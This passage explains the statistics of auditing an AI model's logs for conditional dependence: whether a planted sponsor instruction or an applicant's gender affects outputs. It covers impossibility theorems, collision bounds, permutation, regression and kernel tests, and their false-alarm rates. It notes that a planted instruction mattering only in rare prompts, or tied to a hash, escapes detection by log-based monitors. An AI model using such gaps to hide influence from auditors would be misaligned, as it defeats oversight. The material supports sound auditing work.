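| Pointwise asymptotic level | For each null distribution taken separately, the rate falls to α or below as n grows | Limiting power above α against every dependence, but not 100% against all of them |

The uniform version allows almost no extra power. If the worst false alarm rate from some n onwards is 6%, the monitor can ignore one rejection in six at random and get a test that is valid at 5% and keeps five-sixths of the power. Shah and Peters's theorem then applies to this new test.

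Pointwise level is a weaker requirement, and statisticians routinely rely on it. The ordinary t-test for a zero mean has only pointwise level among distributions with finite variance, yet its power tends to 100% against every nonzero mean, despite Bahadur and Savage's theorem. A test with that property is called consistent. The t-test gave reason to hope for a consistent test of conditional independence with pointwise level.

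In 2012, László Györfi and Harro Walk published a test that seemed to be consistent. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) reported a gap in the proof. The proof assumed that independence at each value of C implies independence within a range of values, the same mistake as in the earlier example of binning applicants by experience. A proposition about the kernel conditional independence test, published in 2011 by Zhang, Peters and others, would also have implied that a consistent test exists. Sutherland found that its proof sketch assumes that estimated quantities have a property that only the true ones have. When she asked about it, one of the authors replied that they had already noticed the gap and did not know how to close it.

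*Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) nearly settles the question. It shows that no test based on rounded measurements is consistent, however finely the monitor rounds them, if the distribution is unrestricted and C has no isolated values. It leaves open the case where the distribution has a density.

### What Sutherland settled

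Sutherland settled the question in September 2026 for both rounded and exact measurements. For any test with pointwise level α and any small positive number ε, there is a distribution in which O and S are dependent given C, but the test's limiting power against it is at most α + ε. So no such test is consistent against every alternative.

Given any supposedly consistent test, her proof builds a single null distribution on which the test fails. She divides the range of C into slabs, each with a small share of the probability, and puts a real dependence in the first slab. With that dependence present, a consistent test must reject almost every time at some sample size n₁. She then replaces the real dependence with stripes like those above, thin enough that the test's rejection rate at n₁ barely changes. She also makes the later slabs' combined probability so small that a log of n₁ records will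 almost certainly contain nothing from them.

Then she does the same in the second slab, which gives a larger sample size n₂, and so on without end. In the finished distribution every slab contains stripes, so conditional independence holds. But the test rejects almost every time at all of these sample sizes, so its false alarm rate never settles at 5%.

Tests with pointwise level can nevertheless do far more than Shah and Peters's theorem allows for valid ones. Sutherland defines a measure of dependence, Δ, which lies between 0 and 1 and is zero exactly when O and S are conditionally independent given C. It averages the gap between P(O, S | C) and P(O | C) × P(S | C) over C and over a long list of possible events. She also gives an estimate of Δ that converges to the true value for every distribution, though at no guaranteed speed. The monitor picks a threshold δ and rejects with probability

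α + (1 − α) × min(1, estimated Δ / δ).

Suppose α = 5% and δ = 0.1. If the null hypothesis is true, the estimate shrinks to zero and the rejection rate tends to 5%. Under any dependence, the rate tends to more than 5%. It tends to 24% if Δ is 0.02, and to 100% if Δ is at least δ. Lowering δ towards zero as the log grows would make the test consistent, but by Sutherland's theorem there would then be a null distribution for which the false alarm rate approaches 100% along some sequence of growing sample sizes.

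I would not rely on this test in an audit. All of these rates are limits as the number of records grows, but a real log has a fixed number. Shah and Peters's inequality still applies there, so for any dependence, there is some null distribution on which the test's false alarm rate is at least about as high as its power against that dependence.

### Is the construction contrived?

The theorem relies on an adversary hiding the dependence, for instance in the thirtieth decimal of a test score, which no real hiring model reads. He et al. object, on roughly these grounds, that the theorem does not explain why popular tests fail so often on ordinary data. They trace those failures to errors in estimating how O and S vary with C. They also prove that a monitor who knew these relationships exactly could run a valid test with power against every dependence, so the whole difficulty lies in learning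 them.

The theorem is therefore an extreme case of an ordinary problem. A test raises a false alarm when C affects both O and S in a way the monitor's adjustment misses. No adjustment would find a pattern in the thirtieth decimal, but a moderately complicated pattern can also cause a false alarm when the log is modest in size.

Sutherland shows that her theorem also holds when the test only has to keep its level on null distributions with a continuous density, in which the distribution of O and S changes continuously with C. The monitor therefore needs a limit on how fast that distribution can change with C, not just the assumption that it changes smoothly.

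Some software is also designed to behave like the thirtieth decimal. A hash function turns a text into a number that changes unpredictably when any character changes. Suppose a company hashes each prompt to decide whether to add a sponsor's instruction, and another team uses the same hash to decide which of two model versions will answer. One version happens to recommend the sponsor more often, with or without the instruction. The logs will show a strong association between the instruction and the recommendation, and adjusting for the prompt's topic or length won't remove it. But the exact prompt determines both the instruction and the version, so O and S are conditionally independent given C.

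### What the theorem means for a particular audit

A particular audit may still be correct despite the theorem, and its test may well have a 5% false alarm rate on the distribution that produced the monitor's log. But the log alone can't establish that, so the monitor has to make an assumption and defend it. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* lists the usual assumptions: a known parametric model, a known or accurately estimated distribution of S given C, a restriction on the shape of the relationship, or smoothness.

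Smoothness shows what such an assumption buys. Suppose the monitor shuffles S within bins of C, each of width h. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that the false alarm rate is then at most

α + L × h × √(2n),

where L limits how much the distribution of S can change per unit of C, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Let C run from 0 to 1 and let L be 1. To keep the excess down to one percentage point with 10,000 records, the monitor needs about 14,000 bins, which leaves less than one record per bin and very little to shuffle. With a million records there are about seven per bin. The bound is a worst case, and wider bins may do no harm in practice, but then the guarantee is gone.

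Smoothness also limits how weak a dependence the monitor can detect. Neykov and colleagues worked out the best possible rate when C is a single number and O and S each take a few values. At that rate, halving the smallest dependence a test can reliably detect requires about 5.7 times as many records, compared with four times in simpler problems.

The binning bound requires only that the distribution of S change smoothly with C. The model's output can vary erratically with C. Boeken and colleagues likewise need only one of the two relationships to be regular. This matters in an audit because a monitor often knows more about where S came from than about what the model does with its input. It is fairly plausible that the proportion of women changes gradually with years of experience, but much less plausible that the frequency of a planted instruction changes gradually across prompts if software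 decides when to insert it. If the monitor assigns S at random, the distribution of S given C is known, and the theorem no longer rules out a valid test with power.

A company that disputes an audit can always reply that some fine detail of C explains the association, and the theorem implies that no log can rule this out completely. The reply deserves more weight if the company can name the detail. If the dispute is about the sponsor's instruction, the company could produce the hash function, and the monitor could then compare prompts that went to the same model version. If it is about an applicant's gender, the company would need to explain why an obscure feature of the application correlates with both the applicant's gender and the model's decision.

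## When the conditioning variable is text that never repeats

A prompt is a finite string of characters, so C is discrete when it is text, and the theorem for continuous C does not formally apply. This helps little, because shuffling S among records with the same prompt requires repeated prompts, and long prompts almost never repeat.

### The collision bound

Two records collide if they have the same value of C. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, a 2022 paper by Ilmun Kim and colleagues, shows that the difficulty comes from a lack of collisions, whether C is continuous or discrete. Suppose a test has a false alarm rate of at most α for every null distribution with a discrete C. Choose any whole number J that is at least n(n − 1), and let ρ be the probability that J independent draws of C are all different. Then, for every distribution with a real dependence,

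power ≤ αρ + (1 − ρ) + n(n − 1)/J.

The proof extends the short proof in the last section, which drew the log at random from a very long list. The J records on the list are called ghost samples because nobody observes them. The term n(n − 1)/J accounts for the chance of drawing the same record twice. With probability ρ, the prompts on the list are all different, and the test rejects at most α of the time, as before. With probability 1 − ρ, some prompt occurs twice, and the proof allows for the test rejecting every time.

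Suppose a monitor has 1,000 logs, tests at the 5% level, and faces 10^18 equally likely prompts. That is about 60 bits of information, less than a typical paragraph contains. A longer list shrinks the last term but makes a repeated prompt more likely, and J = 10^8 is close to the best compromise. The chance of a repeat on the list is then about J²/(2 × 10^18) = 0.005, so ρ is 0.995 and the bound is

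0.05 × 0.995 + 0.005 + 0.010 ≈ 0.065.

No valid test has more than about 6.5% power, however strong the dependence.

A more direct argument shows that even this figure is too optimistic. Suppose we draw one pair of O and S for each possible prompt, from the true distribution given that prompt, and fix that pair permanently. The prompt now determines both, so the null hypothesis is true and the test rejects at most α of the time, whichever pairs were drawn. But if no prompt occurs twice in the log, the test cannot distinguish pairs fixed in advance from pairs drawn on the spot. Its power against the real dependence is therefore at most α plus the probability that some prompt repeats in the log. With 1,000 entries and 10^18 possible prompts, that probability is about one in two trillion. The monitor would need about 1.4 billion entries to expect one repeat.

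Real prompts are not equally likely. Many users type the same greeting, and companies send the same template thousands of times, so a real log contains repeated prompts. The monitor can shuffle within groups of identical prompts, but the result covers only those prompts. If the output depends on S only in prompts too rare to repeat, the direct argument still applies, and no valid test on the logs will find the dependence. For example, a planted instruction that matters only in long, personal conversations would go undetected.

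A monitor with white-box access might hold a layer's activations fixed instead of the text. Activations are also discrete, because computers store them in finite precision, but a layer of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 2^65,536 possible states. Two records are unlikely to share a state unless the model processed the same text in both. Rounding the numbers would produce more matches, but the matched records may still differ in a detail that affects both S and O.

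### How many repeats a test needs

When prompts do repeat, the next problem is how often they must. Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, answered this for the case where O and S each take two values and C takes M values. Up to a constant factor, the number of records a test needs is

max( √M/ε², min( M^(7/8)/ε, M^(6/7)/ε^(8/7) ) ),

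where ε is the smallest total variation distance from the null hypothesis that the test must detect. With that many records, their test gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, and no test can guarantee this with substantially fewer.

For a million prompts and a distance of 0.1, the first term is 100,000 and the other two are about 1.8 million and 1.9 million. The monitor therefore needs about 1.8 million records, up to the constant factor, or nearly two per prompt. For 10^18 prompts, the formula gives about 4 × 10^16 records.

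The numbers are large because the test has to detect dependence of either sign. For a single prompt, let p11 be the probability that the planted instruction is present and the assistant recommends the sponsor, p00 the probability of neither, and p10 and p01 the probabilities of one without the other. O and S are independent for that prompt exactly when p11 × p00 = p10 × p01. Canonne and colleagues estimate the square of the difference between these products, so that a positive effect on one prompt can't cancel a negative effect on another. Each term in the square is a product of four probabilities, so an unbiased estimate requires at least four records. The test therefore ignores every prompt that occurs fewer than four times.

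A monitor who can assume that the effect always has the same direction needs only pairs of logs with the same prompt. Suppose half the logs contain the planted instruction, and on every prompt it raises the chance that the output recommends the sponsor from 40% to 60%. The distribution is then at a distance of about 0.1 from conditional independence. With a million equally likely prompts, 20,000 logs contain about 200 pairs with the same prompt. In about 52 of these pairs, exactly one log has the instruction and exactly one recommends the sponsor. On average, the log with the instruction makes the recommendation in 36 of the 52 pairs, and the other log makes it in 16. Without a dependence, the 52 would tend to split evenly. A one-sided test of that split has a power of about 85% and uses roughly a hundredth of the number of logs given by the formula. But it would miss the sign-flip model,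 because that model's opposite effects on different prompts cancel out.

Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2023) made the more general test practical in *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions*. The test's original threshold contained an unspecified constant. They replaced that threshold with one set by shuffling among records that share a value of C, which keeps the level exact, and proved that the test still needs the same number of records up to a constant factor.

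They also proved that the standard chi-squared test can lose all its power when values of C greatly outnumber records. The test adds up a measure of dependence over all values of C and compares the total with a threshold that grows with the number of values. For a million prompts and a 5% significance level, the threshold is about 1,002,000. Each prompt can add at most its number of records, so with 20,000 records the total cannot exceed 20,000. A monitor using this test would therefore find no dependence even if the assistant recommended the sponsor exactly when the instruction was present.

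Testing for conditional independence still requires repeated values of C when dependence is measured by conditional mutual information, I(O; S | C), instead of total variation distance. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) give a test for this measure in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*. When O and S are two-valued and M is large, the number of records the test needs grows as M^(7/8) or M^(6/7), ignoring logarithmic factors. The test compares the log with simulated data in which O and S come from separate records with the same C, and such data are hard to produce for values of C that rarely occur.

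### Shuffling among similar prompts

If exact repeats are too rare, the monitor can group similar prompts and shuffle S within each group. This method, called a local permutation test, relies on the smoothness assumption from the last section, where a monitor with 10,000 records needed about 14,000 bins to control false alarms.

In July 2026, Chen, Hore and Barber published a better bound in a paper also called *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*. They showed that the excess is at most

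4 × Σ (m − 1) × d(S) × d(O),

where Σ adds up over groups and m is the number of records in a group. The term d(S) is the largest total variation distance between the distributions of S for any two prompts in the group, and d(O) is the same for O. Because the bound multiplies the two distances, a group does no harm if either S or O has the same distribution throughout it. If O changes as gradually with C as S does, the monitor with 10,000 records needs only 2,000 bins, with about five records in each.

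The new bound also lets the monitor choose the groups after seeing the prompts, as long as the choice does not use O or S. Fixed bins may crowd most records into a few groups and leave others in groups of their own. With adaptive groups, the monitor can make the sizes equal, for instance by pairing neighbouring values of C. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with values of C scattered over a ring in the plane, the test detected the dependence more often with adaptive groups than with a square grid that had the same average number of points per cell.

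Using smaller groups loses surprisingly little power. Chen and colleagues calculated the loss for a model in which O and S each equal some function of C plus partly shared noise. When the dependence is weak, pairs need about twice as many records as the best possible test, and groups of six need about 20% more. In simulations with 200 to 6,400 records, groups of six came close to the best possible power. When the log was small, the largest groups produced false alarms almost every time. A monitor should generally use small groups, since large ones add so little power.

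The 2022 paper by Kim and colleagues offers another compromise, double binning, which shuffles within small groups but computes the test statistic over larger ones. In a simulation with 100 records, false alarms rose much more slowly than with ordinary binning as the relationship with C became more irregular, though power was slightly lower.

A bigger log makes false alarms from poor matches more likely. Suppose the monitor sorts 10,000 records into 5,000 pairs of similar prompts and uses the one-sided pair test described above. The null hypothesis is true, but in every pair one prompt has a 55% chance of coming with the instruction and a 55% chance of producing a recommendation, while the other has a 45% chance of each. On average, the instruction and the recommendation then fall on the same record in 0.1 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 50 more pairs than they fall on different records. The standard deviation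 of this difference is about 36, so the test raises a false alarm about 40% of the time. With a million records and equally poor matches, the average difference is 5,000 and the standard deviation is about 360, so a false alarm is practically certain.

A bigger log usually allows closer matches, but the matches may not improve fast enough. Chen and colleagues prove that when C is a single number, the average of d(S) × d(O) between neighbouring records always shrinks towards zero as the log grows, but that for some distributions it shrinks arbitrarily slowly. For a test like the pair test, their guarantee requires the average to shrink faster than 1/√n. The monitor has to assume that it does, because this can't be proved from the log.

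### What makes two prompts similar

These results don't specify a distance measure, so the monitor has to choose one. That is easy when the conditioning variable is years of experience, but much harder when it is a prompt. "List suppliers, including sponsors" and "List suppliers, excluding sponsors" differ by one word but have nearly opposite meanings. A measure based on shared words would put them in the same group.

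That mistake can cause frequent false alarms even if it is rare. Suppose the planted line is in memory for 60% of the users who write "including" and 40% of those who write "excluding", perhaps because people who click on "Summarize with AI" buttons mind advertising less. The model ignores the planted line and recommends the sponsor 90% of the time for "including" and 10% of the time for "excluding". If the monitor pairs the two wordings with each other in only 250 of 5,000 pairs, and matches the other pairs perfectly, the one-sided pair test still raises a false alarm about half the time.

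Smoothness is a poor assumption about how a model responds to wording, because a model that follows instructions should react sharply to a word like "not". Embeddings provide a distance between texts, but opposite instructions may still be close together. Describing each prompt in more detail separates them but quickly leaves most groups empty. If the monitor describes a prompt by ten numbers and divides the range of each into 2,000 intervals, there are about 10^33 groups.

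The product in Chen and colleagues' bound suggests a more promising definition of similarity. Two prompts count as similar if S was equally likely to accompany each of them, even if they ask for entirely different things. When S is either present or absent, the monitor can group records by the probability that S is present given the prompt. If O and S are conditionally independent given the full prompt, they are also independent among records with the same probability, so shuffling within these groups is valid. In the supplier example, the monitor would put "including" and "excluding" in separate groups because the planted line accompanies one more often than the other.

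This definition also works for the earlier example, in which a hash of the prompt decided whether to add the sponsor's instruction. There the probability is 0 or 1 for every prompt, so each group contains only records with the instruction or only records without it. Shuffling changes nothing, and the test correctly does not report a dependence. But the monitor can form these groups only if it has the hash rule. Without the rule that determined S, the monitor has to estimate the probability from the text, and errors in the estimate cause false alarms the same way poor matches do.

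## Regression and kernel tests, and why they raise false alarms

Many conditional independence tests use regression instead of matching records. Regression here means any method that learns to predict a number from other variables, whether it fits a straight line or trains a neural network. These tests predict O and S from C, subtract the predictions from the actual values, and check whether what is left of O varies with what is left of S. A regression learns from every record in the log, so the monitor needs no repeated prompts, but the regression's errors can look like a dependence between O and S.

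### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters proposed the generalised covariance measure (GCM) in the same paper as their impossibility theorem. It works for any numeric O and S, including yes-or-no values coded as 1 and 0.

1. Fit one regression that predicts S from C, and another that predicts O from C.
2. For each record, subtract the predictions from the actual values of S and O. The differences are the residuals.
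3. Multiply the record's two residuals to get R.
4. Compute T = √n × (average of R) / (standard deviation of R).
5. At the 5% level, report a dependence if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If O and S are conditionally independent, the predictions are good enough, and the log is large, T follows a standard normal distribution, so the test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time.

In the earlier table of 1,000 applications, 80% of licence holders are men and 60% of licence holders get an invitation. With S = 1 for a man and O = 1 for an invitation, an invited man with a licence has residuals of 0.2 and 0.4, so their product R is 0.08. An invited woman with a licence has residuals of −0.8 and 0.4, so R is −0.32. The products sum to zero over all 1,000 applications, so T is 0 and the test correctly finds no conditional dependence.

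Older tests of partial correlation also compare residuals, but they divide by the separate standard deviations of the two residuals instead of the standard deviation of their product, which can cause false alarms. Shah and Peters give an example in which C is a standard normal variable and O and S each equal C times independent noise. O and S are conditionally independent given C, but both vary more when C is far from zero. The variance of the product of the residuals is then three times the product of their variances, and an older test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about 26% of the time. Testing whether the residuals are independent in every respect would be even worse. Large residuals of O tend to occur in the same records as large residuals of S, so a good independence test would reject independence almost every time in a big log.

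### How prediction errors become false alarms

Now suppose the regressions fail to account for the licence and predict the overall averages for everyone: a 50% chance of being a man and a 35% chance of an invitation. For licence holders, the prediction of S is 30 percentage points too low and the prediction of O is 25 points too low. For everyone else, both are too high by the same amounts. The product of the two errors is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 in both groups, so the average of R is 0.075 instead of zero. T is 10.5, and the test wrongly indicates that gender affects the decision.

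The general case works the same way. Write the residual of S as u + e, where u is the noise that remains when we know the true average of S given C, and e is the error in the regression's estimate of that average. Write the residual of O as v + d in the same way. Then

R = (u + e)(v + d) = uv + ud + ve + ed.

Under conditional independence, uv averages zero. So do ud and ve, because the noise averages zero at every value of C and the errors depend only on C and the data used to fit them. These two terms fade from T as long as both regressions eventually become accurate, however slowly. But nothing makes ed average zero. It adds √n × (average of ed) to the numerator of T, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the size of this term is at most

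√(n × average of e² × average of d²).

The product of the two mean squared errors must therefore shrink faster than 1/n. If both shrink at the same rate, each only has to shrink faster than 1/√n, a much slower rate than the 1/n that an ordinary linear regression achieves when its form is right. An accurate regression can also make up for an inaccurate one. If the monitor knows exactly how S depends on C, e is zero and the term disappears, however badly the other regression predicts the model's output.

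The next table shows how T changes in the licence example as both regressions improve. The 10,000 applications have the same proportions as the original 1,000.

| Error in predicting gender | Error in predicting invitation | T, 1,000 applications | T, 10,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 25 points | 10.5 | 33.1 |
| 15 points | 12.5 points | 3.3 | 10.4 |
| 7.5 points | 6.25 points | 0.9 | 2.8 |
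| None | None | 0 | 0 |

Halving both errors cuts the spurious covariance by three-quarters. But errors too small to cause a false alarm with 1,000 applications can cause one with 10,000, so the regressions have to become more accurate as the log grows.

Whether they can depends on C. When C is a single number, they can if the average of S and the average of O change at a limited rate as C changes. When C consists of d numbers, Shah and Peters's condition requires at least one of these two relationships to have roughly d/2 derivatives. With 20 numbers, that means about ten derivatives, which nobody could check. The requirement is milder if the relationship has a simple form, for example linear with only a few of the numbers mattering.

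Shah and Peters also show how the test fails when the relationships are too complicated. In their simulation, O and S each equal the same wavy function of C plus independent noise, so the null hypothesis is true. They used boosted regression trees, a standard machine learning method, for the predictions. For each sample size (100, 1,000 and 10,000), they found a wave fast enough to push the false alarm rate above 5%. A bigger log lets the regression follow faster waves, but there is always some faster wave it can't follow. The thirtieth-decimal example is an extreme case of the same failure.

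### Dependence that the GCM misses

Perfect regressions would not help the GCM with the sign-flip model, which invites men for engineering and women for nursing. The gender field S is a fair coin whatever the application says, so the best prediction of S is 0, halfway between −1 and +1. The best prediction of O is also 0. The residuals are therefore S and O themselves, and

R = S × O = S² × h(C) = h(C).

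R is +1 for every engineering application and −1 for every nursing application, so it averages zero. T has the same distribution as it would if the model ignored gender, so the test's power stays at about 5% whether the log holds a thousand records or a billion.

A monitor who suspected this could multiply R by +1 for engineering and by −1 for nursing before averaging. Every product would then be +1. *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure* (Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann, 2021) turns this into a general test by multiplying each R by a weight that depends on C, and offers two ways to choose the weight.

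The simpler version uses a fixed list of weights. When C is one number, the default list has eight: a constant, which gives the ordinary GCM, and seven that switch from −1 to +1 at different values of C. The test takes the largest result and compares it with a stricter threshold to account for trying several weights. With seven weights per number plus the constant, a C with 100 numbers needs 701 weights, and the stricter threshold reduces the test's power.

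The other version learns the weights from part of the log. The monitor uses those records to predict the sign of R from C, then weights each remaining record by its predicted sign. The weights have to come from separate records because the monitor could otherwise weight each record by the sign of its own R, which would make T positive whatever the data.

If O and S are both yes-or-no variables, they are conditionally independent given C exactly when their covariance is zero at every value of C. The learned version can then detect any dependence in a large enough log, provided the regressions are accurate and can learn the sign pattern. Learning that pattern is plausible for engineering and nursing posts but hopeless if the sign depends on a hash of the application.

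The weighted versions of the GCM can detect more kinds of dependence than the plain GCM, but they have less power against simple ones. In a simulation with 200 records, Scheidegger and colleagues found that the plain GCM did best when the dependence was nearly linear. As the dependence became quadratic, its power fell to about 5%, while both weighted versions kept considerable power.

### Looking for the right transformation of S

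Some dependences can't be detected with any weight. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (Lundborg, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which S and C are independent normal variables and O equals S² plus noise. For instance, a model might give higher scores to applicants whose age S is far from the average in either direction. Older applicants raise the covariance between S and O and younger ones lower it by the same amount, so it is zero at every value of C, and multiplying it by a weight leaves it at zero.

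The projected covariance measure first constructs a better quantity than S to compare with O. On one half of the log, it predicts O from S and C together and subtracts the part that C alone can predict. The difference estimates how much S changes the prediction for each record. The method divides this by an estimate of how noisy O is for such records to get a function f(S, C). On the other half of the log, it runs the GCM with f(S, C) in place of S. It reports a dependence only if T is large and positive, because any covariance between f and O should be positive. In the age example, f is close to a multiple of S² − 1, which has a strong covariance with O. The method can also detect the sign-flip model if the regression captures the opposite effects of gender in the two kinds of post.

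Under the null hypothesis there is no dependence to find, so f shrinks towards zero as the log grows, and the numerator and denominator of T shrink with it. Lundborg and colleagues use a linear model to explain why the test can still work. In that model, f is a tiny coefficient times S, plus a part that depends only on C and that the next regression removes. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the size of the coefficient and leaves only its sign.

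A more obvious test is to check whether a model predicts O better with S than without it. If the monitor estimates the two prediction errors on separate halves of the log, chance differences between the halves hide any improvement much smaller than 1/√n. In linear models, the projected covariance measure can detect improvements of order 1/n. With 10,000 records, these limits are 0.01 and 0.0001, up to constant factors.

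The method needs five regressions and computes its final statistic from only half the log. The random split can also change the verdict, so an auditor and a company could reach opposite conclusions from the same log with the same software. Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging T over many splits, though they expect this to make the test somewhat too cautious. False alarms still depend on prediction errors, now in the regressions that predict O and f from C.

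The test also checks only for changes in the average of O, so it would miss a planted instruction that made a model's ratings more erratic without changing their average. This doesn't matter for a yes-or-no output, because the average determines the whole distribution.

### The kernel test

The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) checks many transformations of O, S and C at once. It rests on a characterisation that He and colleagues prove: O and S are conditionally independent given C exactly when

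average of w(C) × (f(O) − E[f(O) | C]) × (g(S) − E[g(S) | C]) = 0

for all functions f, g and w with finite variance. E[f(O) | C] is the average of f(O) among cases with the same C. The GCM checks one choice, with f(O) = O, g(S) = S and w = 1. The weighted version varies w but leaves f and g alone.

No monitor can try every function, but a kernel covers a very large family of smooth ones. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two values are. The common Gaussian kernel is

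k(c, c′) = exp(−(c − c′)² / 2ℓ²).

The kernel k(c, c′) equals 1 when c and c′ are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length scale ℓ. Each kernel corresponds to a list of features, often infinitely long, such that k(c, c′) is the sum of the products of matching features of c and c′. The computer evaluates the kernel directly, without writing out the list.

The conditional mean embedding of O is the average feature list of O among cases with a given C. If the only feature is O itself, the embedding is the ordinary average that the GCM predicts. With a Gaussian kernel, the embedding determines the whole distribution of O given C, so it changes even if only the spread of O changes and the average stays the same.

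The test estimates these embeddings by regression and subtracts them from the features of each record. It then compares records in pairs:

KCI = average over pairs of k(cᵢ, cⱼ) × aᵢⱼ × bᵢⱼ.

Here aᵢⱼ is the inner product of the remainders of O in records i and j, which measures how closely the two remainders agree, and bᵢⱼ is the same for S. If O and S are conditionally independent and the embeddings are exact, the average is zero apart from chance variation. Two records with similar C raise the average if their remainders agree for both O and S or disagree for both.

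If the only feature of O is O itself, and the only feature of S is S itself, then aᵢⱼ × bᵢⱼ is Rᵢ × Rⱼ, the product of two values of R from the GCM. If the kernel on C is also 1 for every pair, KCI is roughly the square of the average of R. This is why He and colleagues call the GCM nearly a special case of KCI. The GCM differs in that it divides by a standard deviation and keeps the sign of the average.

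In the sign-flip example, R is +1 for engineering and −1 for nursing. If the kernel is 1 for every pair, pairs from the same kind of post contribute +1 and mixed pairs contribute −1, so the total is about zero. If the kernel is instead 0 for mixed pairs, only the positive contributions remain and KCI is about 1/2.

To set a threshold, He and colleagues use a wild bootstrap. They give each record a random sign, multiply each pair's contribution by both records' signs, and recompute the statistic. Repeating this many times shows how large KCI tends to be when its true value is zero. Unlike the permutation test, this method has no exact guarantee, because the regressions may already have pushed the true value above zero.

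### True averages and estimated ones

As mentioned earlier, He and colleagues constructed a valid test for a monitor who knows the conditional mean embeddings exactly. It rejects when KCI exceeds

32 × √(ln(1/α) / (n − 1)),

if no kernel gives a value above 1. This threshold is extremely cautious. In the sign-flip example, where KCI is 1/2, the log would need about 12,300 records before the threshold fell below 1/2 at the 5% level.

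The difficulty lies in estimating the embeddings, because the product ed from the GCM then returns. *Why testing conditional independence is so hard?*, Zheng He's plain-language account of the work, compares the two situations under the null hypothesis:

| | Average of KCI | Size of chance variation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact averages | 0 | Shrinks like 1/n |
| Estimated averages with fixed errors | A constant above 0 | Shrinks like 1/√n |

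The usual thresholds are calculated as if the averages were exact, so they also shrink like 1/n. If a monitor trains the two regressions once and then applies the test to more and more new records, KCI settles at a constant above zero while the threshold keeps falling, so the false alarm rate approaches 100%. The threshold stays correct only if the bias shrinks faster than 1/n.

Training the regressions on separate data does not remove the bias. Regressions tend to smooth out sharp features, so if O and S both rise steeply in the same range of C, both predictions are likely to be too low there, even if the two regressions share no training records. O and S are then both higher than predicted in the same records, and the test reports this as a dependence.

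### Tuning the test can tune it to the errors

The kernel on C determines which records the test compares. Earlier work usually reused a kernel that predicted O or S well, but He and colleagues argue that this can be a poor choice. They imagine two machine parts whose behaviour follows slow trends in vibration data but which are coupled by a fast resonance, so a kernel suited to the trends blurs the resonance.

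In their simulated version, C is a standard normal variable, O is cos(C) plus noise, and S is exp(C) plus noise. Under the alternative, the correlation between the two noises is sin(βC), which alternates between positive and negative as C changes and averages zero. The GCM cannot detect this. KCI can, but only if its length scale ℓ suits β. When β = 3, their formula gives a true KCI value roughly 300 times smaller at ℓ = 3 than at ℓ = 0.3. A very short length scale also fails, because too few pairs are close enough to count.

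He et al. choose the length scale that maximises an estimate of KCI divided by its standard deviation. They choose it using the training records and run the test on other records. In the simulation with β = 3, the tuned test missed few real dependences, while the standard test missed many.

Tuning the kernel can cause many false alarms. When the null hypothesis is true, the only pattern left to find is the product of the regression errors, so tuning picks a kernel that makes this product stand out. With 200 training records, false alarms rose sharply over a certain range of length scales, and tuning tended to choose from that range. With 1,000 training records, the false alarm rate stayed under control at every length scale. The test itself used 200 records in both cases.

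In a harder simulation, C had three coordinates. The regressions were trained on 200 records, the test used another 200, and the nominal level was 5%.

| | False alarm rate | Rate of missed dependences |
|---|---|---|
| O, S and their dependence all involve the same coordinate of C | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| O, S and their dependence each involve a different coordinate | 0.10 | 0.08 |

When O and S follow the same coordinate, the errors overlap and the false alarm rate is 0.21, about four times the nominal 5%. The perfect detection in that row is less impressive than it looks, because the same errors also make the test more likely to reject when there is a real dependence. Each rate comes from 100 runs, so the standard error is about 0.04 for the rate of 0.21 and about 0.03 for the rate of 0.10. The rate of 0.21 is clearly too high, and 0.10 probably is too.

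Both rows used tuned kernels, but tuning did not cause the 0.21. Where all three relationships shared a coordinate, tuning slightly reduced false alarms, probably because it made the test ignore the two irrelevant coordinates. In the other scenario, tuning increased false alarms when the regressions had too little training. Wang et al., who independently proposed a similar way of tuning kernels in 2025, recommended a grid search because they found gradient-based optimisation unstable. He et al. reply that gradient-based tuning works well once the regressions are accurate.

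He and colleagues also repeated an earlier study's experiment on photographs of faces, which tested whether a person's age depends on the full photograph, given the same photograph with one region masked out. The earlier study predicted age from the masked photograph using a neural network pretrained on a large image collection. Its p-values stayed above 5%, which suggested that the masked regions were not essential for judging age. He and colleagues trained the same network from scratch. It predicted age less accurately, and the p-values fell for every region. Nobody knows the correct answer for these photographs, but both runs used the same ones, so the change came from the network, and an auditor using the less accurate network would have seen more evidence of dependence.

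### The gap in the 2011 proof

KCI's reputation rested partly on a theoretical guarantee. The 2011 paper that introduced the test showed that, under the null hypothesis and with the true conditional means, n × KCI approaches the distribution of a weighted sum of squared normal variables. A monitor can calculate a threshold from that distribution. The paper then made the stronger claim that the same limit holds when ridge regression estimates the means, as it does in the software.

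The paper only sketched an argument for going from true means to estimated ones, which is the gap described earlier. Subtracting a true mean leaves a remainder that averages zero at every value of C, but subtracting an estimated mean can leave a pattern behind. The sketch therefore did not establish that the usual threshold keeps the intended false alarm rate.

The claim would imply a consistent test, which Sutherland's theorem rules out, so it can't be proved without an added assumption about how O and S vary with C. The test may still work well where the regressions are accurate, but an auditor can't cite the 2011 result as proof of their accuracy.

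### Checking the regressions

Shah and Peters's main argument for the GCM is that it is easier to judge whether a regression predicts well than whether an assumption about the entire joint distribution is true. This is an advantage because auditors can compare regressions and look for mistakes. But the test depends on how close the predictions are to the true average, which no log contains.

Measuring prediction error on records that the regression has not seen is, on its own, much too coarse a check. Suppose the noise in O and in S has a variance of 1, and both predictions are off by 0.1 in the same direction on every record. With 10,000 records, this shifts T by about 1 and raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 17%. Yet the mean squared error of each regression rises only from 1 to 1.01, which is less than the variation of about 0.014 expected from chance alone.

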